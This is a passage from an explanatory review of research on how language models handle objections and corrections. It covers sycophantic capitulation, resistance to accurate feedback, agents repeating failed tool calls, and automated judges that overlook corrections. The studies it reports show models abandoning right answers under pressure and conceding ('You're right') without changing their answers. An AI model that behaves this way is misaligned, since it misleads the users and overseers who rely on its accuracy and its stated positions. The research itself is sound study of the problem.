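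The improvement probably came from extra thinking rather than from the objection itself, since every answer got the same objection. Lee's models had to choose their first answers immediately, without written reasoning, so the long reply was their first chance to work through the question. Lee didn't test whether they would have improved just as much if asked to think at length without being challenged. The practical advice is still sound, because a model that has to reply to a challenge in one line has little chance to find its mistake.

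Reasoning also seems to make models more selective about when they give in. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), models give in more often when their first answer was wrong, and written reasoning protects right answers more than wrong ones. Both patterns help a model gain as many right answers as it loses. But even with long replies, Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11.3 percent of the right answers it had been at least 90 percent sure of.

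A model's tone is also a poor indicator of whether it has changed its answer. OLMo opened about 80 percent of its long replies with a concession such as "You're right", but often kept its answer.

### An overseer who objects for a reason

Objecting to everything is a strange way for a ward manager to behave. Suppose she objects to a share h of wrong answers and a share f of right ones. The formula becomes

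change in accuracy = (1 − a) × h × c − a × f × k

When a model with 80 percent accuracy is challenged on every answer and corrects 40 percent of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls if it abandons more than 10 percent of the right ones. If an overseer objects to only 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones, the model can abandon up to 40 percent of the right answers she challenges before its accuracy falls. Tests that challenge every answer therefore make giving in look more harmful than it would be with a well-informed overseer. They are a better guide to how a model will treat a user who types "are you sure?" out of habit.

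An overseer can also give the model an answer to switch to. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the two parts of a message like "that's wrong, it's Hopper" by sending models the objection alone, an answer alone, or both. The main tests used open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and factual questions with short answers. Nearly all of the effect came from the named answer. Models switched to the right answer when Tran supplied it, and often to a wrong answer when Tran supplied one. The objection alone made them abandon right answers but rarely led them to correct wrong ones.

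Qwen2.5-7B was still wrong on 81 trivia questions after being asked once to answer again. Further requests fixed two of these errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. Giving the model the right answer fixed 75 to 95 percent, depending on the wording.

This looks inconsistent with Lee's results, where many successful corrections followed bare objections, but the tasks were different. Lee's models could reason about four options, and a model that abandons a wrong option and guesses among the rest has a one in three chance of being right. Tran's models had to recall a name, and thinking longer won't help much if they don't know it. Tran also asked for brief answers and, in the 81-question test, had already removed the errors that were easiest to fix.

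The high repair rate doesn't show that the models checked the answer they were given, because Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B usually copied it word for word. When Tran gave models a sentence from a search engine instead, they fixed 67 to 76 percent of the persistent errors if the sentence contained the right answer, and at most about 16 percent if it didn't. Sentences without the right answer also made models abandon up to 70 percent of the answers they had gotten right.

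A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer probably misleads a model more than an objection does. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave newer models misleading suggestions on a set of exercises. When the suggestion came with a wrong solution written by another model, performance fell by 34 percent on average, compared with 11 and 7 percent when it was presented in two other ways. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, which were among the best without suggestions, became highly vulnerable, while Gemini 3 Flash held up best. A model that is good at a task can therefore still be swayed by a bad argument about it.

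### Near-ideal feedback that doesn't work

A model can also fail to improve when the overseer is right and explains why. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on their wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. It could see the right answer, all earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. It explained the mistake, and a filter removed the final answer if the feedback contained it. The models receiving feedback were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning.

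The researchers tested models on nine tasks in mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Every model fell short of the score the researchers estimated it would reach if it made full use of the feedback. The best models were 15 to 25 percent short on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 percent short on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap on that test amounts to a handful of problems.

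Models did much better with detailed feedback than when told only that an answer was wrong. After ten rounds, Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3 percent on AIME with the details and about 47 percent without them. On GPQA, it scored 96.5 percent with them and about 86 percent without them.

The lower GPQA score is perhaps the clearest sign of stubbornness. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that ruled out every option it had tried would find the right one by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. Maverick had ten rounds and still got about one question in seven wrong. On other multiple-choice tests, the researchers saw models keep returning to one or two options after being told those options were wrong.

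On four of the tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that the two versions of Claude still made at the end. It attributed 63 to 100 percent of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model failed to use clear, accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human checkers agreed with its labels 96 percent of the time.

Some of these errors may not be resistance, because a model can accept a correction and still be unable to carry it out. No model scored above 20 percent on a multiplication task that applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to ordinary numbers, though most did far better at ordinary multiplication. A hint about a trivia question is also little use to a model that has never learned the name. Tran's models fixed most of their persistent errors when given the answer itself.

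Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- **Confidence.** Models that gave higher probabilities to their first answers were no more or less likely to correct them.
- **Familiarity.** Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on questions about people and things whose Wikipedia pages get more visits.
- **Complexity.** Problems that needed more reasoning steps didn't produce noticeably more resistance.
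- **The questions themselves.** Different models got stuck on different questions.

The first result is surprising, since Kumaran and colleagues found that confident models changed their answers less often. The results may differ because the studies measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues used the probability of a single choice, adjusted to match how often the model was right, while this study averaged the unadjusted probabilities of all the words in a long answer.

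Making the models' answers more random in each round helped only slightly. Generating 25 answers each time and discarding any the model had already tried worked better, but scores stayed below the estimated maximum. These models were from late 2024 and early 2025, and the problem may have shrunk since. With exact feedback on writing tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 eventually met almost every requirement.

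### How a record of failure can cause more of it

AI agents that use software tools get corrections from the software itself. When a tool call fails, the system usually adds the call and its error message to the conversation so that the model can try something else. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that this made six small models more likely to repeat the failed call. The models came from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

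Gumaan gave each model the same conversation before and after a failed call and calculated the probability of four possible next calls. On average, the failed call's share of their combined probability rose from 6 to 54 percent after the failure. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they produced that exact call in 19 percent of cases after the failure and in none before it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one, "Call recorded." This splits the effect in two:

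total change = effect of the call being in the conversation + effect of marking it as a failure

Each term is a change in the logarithm of the call's probability, summed over every token in the call, which is why the totals are large. For the smallest model, the total was 23.9, of which 21.7 came from the call's presence and 2.2 from the error message. Across the models, the call's presence accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The models copied the call, and the error message did little to stop them. In a second test with broken computer programs, error messages slightly discouraged repetition, but the tendency to copy was far stronger.

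This explains why some obvious remedies didn't work. Longer error messages with hints about the right call made almost no difference, and neither did telling the model not to repeat failed calls. Repeating the failed call in the error message made things worse. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76 percent of the effect.

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 tasks by itself:

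| What the system did after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also told the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Deleted all trace of the call | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the failed call worked worst because the model always chose its most likely next word, so it made the same call again when given the same conversation. Some randomness would presumably help. Blocking repeated calls stopped most of the loops but didn't lead to more completed tasks, probably because such a small model often couldn't produce a useful alternative. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls was the only change that clearly improved the completion rate, even though it had no clear effect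 on repetition, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why.

The effect was weaker in larger models from the same family. Extending the trend suggests that the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but this is little more than a guess, since leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion. The effect also differs from the stubbornness Kumaran and colleagues found, since Gemma readily changed a planted wrong answer. A model that repeats itself may be holding to its answer or only copying it, and copying is easier to fix from outside the model.

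### What a user's comment adds

Most real feedback is less detailed than a worked explanation and less literal than an error message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much such feedback helps. They started with good answers to difficult questions and had Gemini 3 Flash introduce one mistake into each, such as a missing safety condition or a reversed cause and effect. Gemini also wrote user-style comments on each mistake at three levels of detail. Then Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B tried to improve the answers with and without a comment.

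| Comment | Mistakes fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Mistakes fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. Even the vaguest comment helped. Qwen3-8B, the weaker model, gained more at every level, and it improved most when it was told how to fix the mistake, not just what the mistake was. Gemini gained less because it could find most of the mistakes without help.

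The researchers also tested comments from 1,000 real conversations, after leaving out comments that expressed only personal taste. The share of issues resolved rose from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 percent for Qwen. These figures are less reliable because another model judged whether each issue was resolved, and human checkers agreed with it only weakly, though they agreed with it well on the planted mistakes.

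A second test suggests that automated grading can hide these gains. The researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose the better of two revisions, one written with the comment and one without. When Gemini 3 Flash had revised the planted mistakes, the judge preferred the version written without the comment 38 percent of the time and the version written with it 27 percent, and called the rest ties. Even when only the revision written with the comment had fixed the mistake, the judge chose it just 55 percent of the time. The judge seems to have given too much weight to style, and it did worst on mistakes that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't find alone. Using such a judge to reward a model in training could teach the model to ignore the corrections it needs most.

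Every answer in this experiment contained a mistake, so a model could do well by always giving in. The same is true of *Feedback Friction*, where only wrong answers got feedback. Studies of sycophancy often have the reverse problem, because they count only the right answers that a model abandons and so would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers.

### Trying to reduce both errors

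It's easy to reduce one error by increasing the other. Lee used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, to try to stop Qwen3-4B from giving in. Under the strongest version, the model abandoned none of its right answers, down from 6.1 percent, but it also corrected only 1.5 percent of its wrong answers, down from 13.8 percent. Its overall accuracy didn't change. The models in this test had to answer without reasoning first, so steering might work better when they can reason.

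A more selective version applied the pattern only when the model's first answer was probably right. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, this would have raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points. Lee's best estimates distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well, but using them raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Telling the model not to change its answer without a reason also had no measurable effect when replies were short.

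Training might do better, but Lee observes that most work on sycophancy has counted only the right answers that models abandon. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues suggest the opposite kind of training, to make models more receptive to feedback. To address both errors, developers could have an overseer object to right and wrong answers alike, then reward the model only for whether its final answer is correct. The break-even formula would then measure what the training improves, so a model would gain nothing by becoming more stubborn if it missed one more correction for each extra right answer it kept.

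What the model learns would still depend on the overseer. An overseer who objected only to wrong answers would teach it to give in every time, and one who objected to everything would teach it that objections carry no information. If the model is right 80 percent of the time and the overseer objects to 80 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of right ones, half of her objections are justified. A model trained with her would learn that an objection means a 50 percent chance that it is wrong, which is too much trust in a careless user and too little in the ward manager reading this morning's admissions. Varying the overseer's accuracy and stating it in the prompt might help. Kumaran and colleagues' models already used this information, changing their answers more often when the stated accuracy was higher, although the three models whose confidence the researchers could measure over-reacted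 to opposing advice on average.

None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and many used models small enough to run on a single computer. Newer models may make both errors less often. To find out, testers would need to challenge both right and wrong answers, let the models reply in full, and report how often each error occurs.
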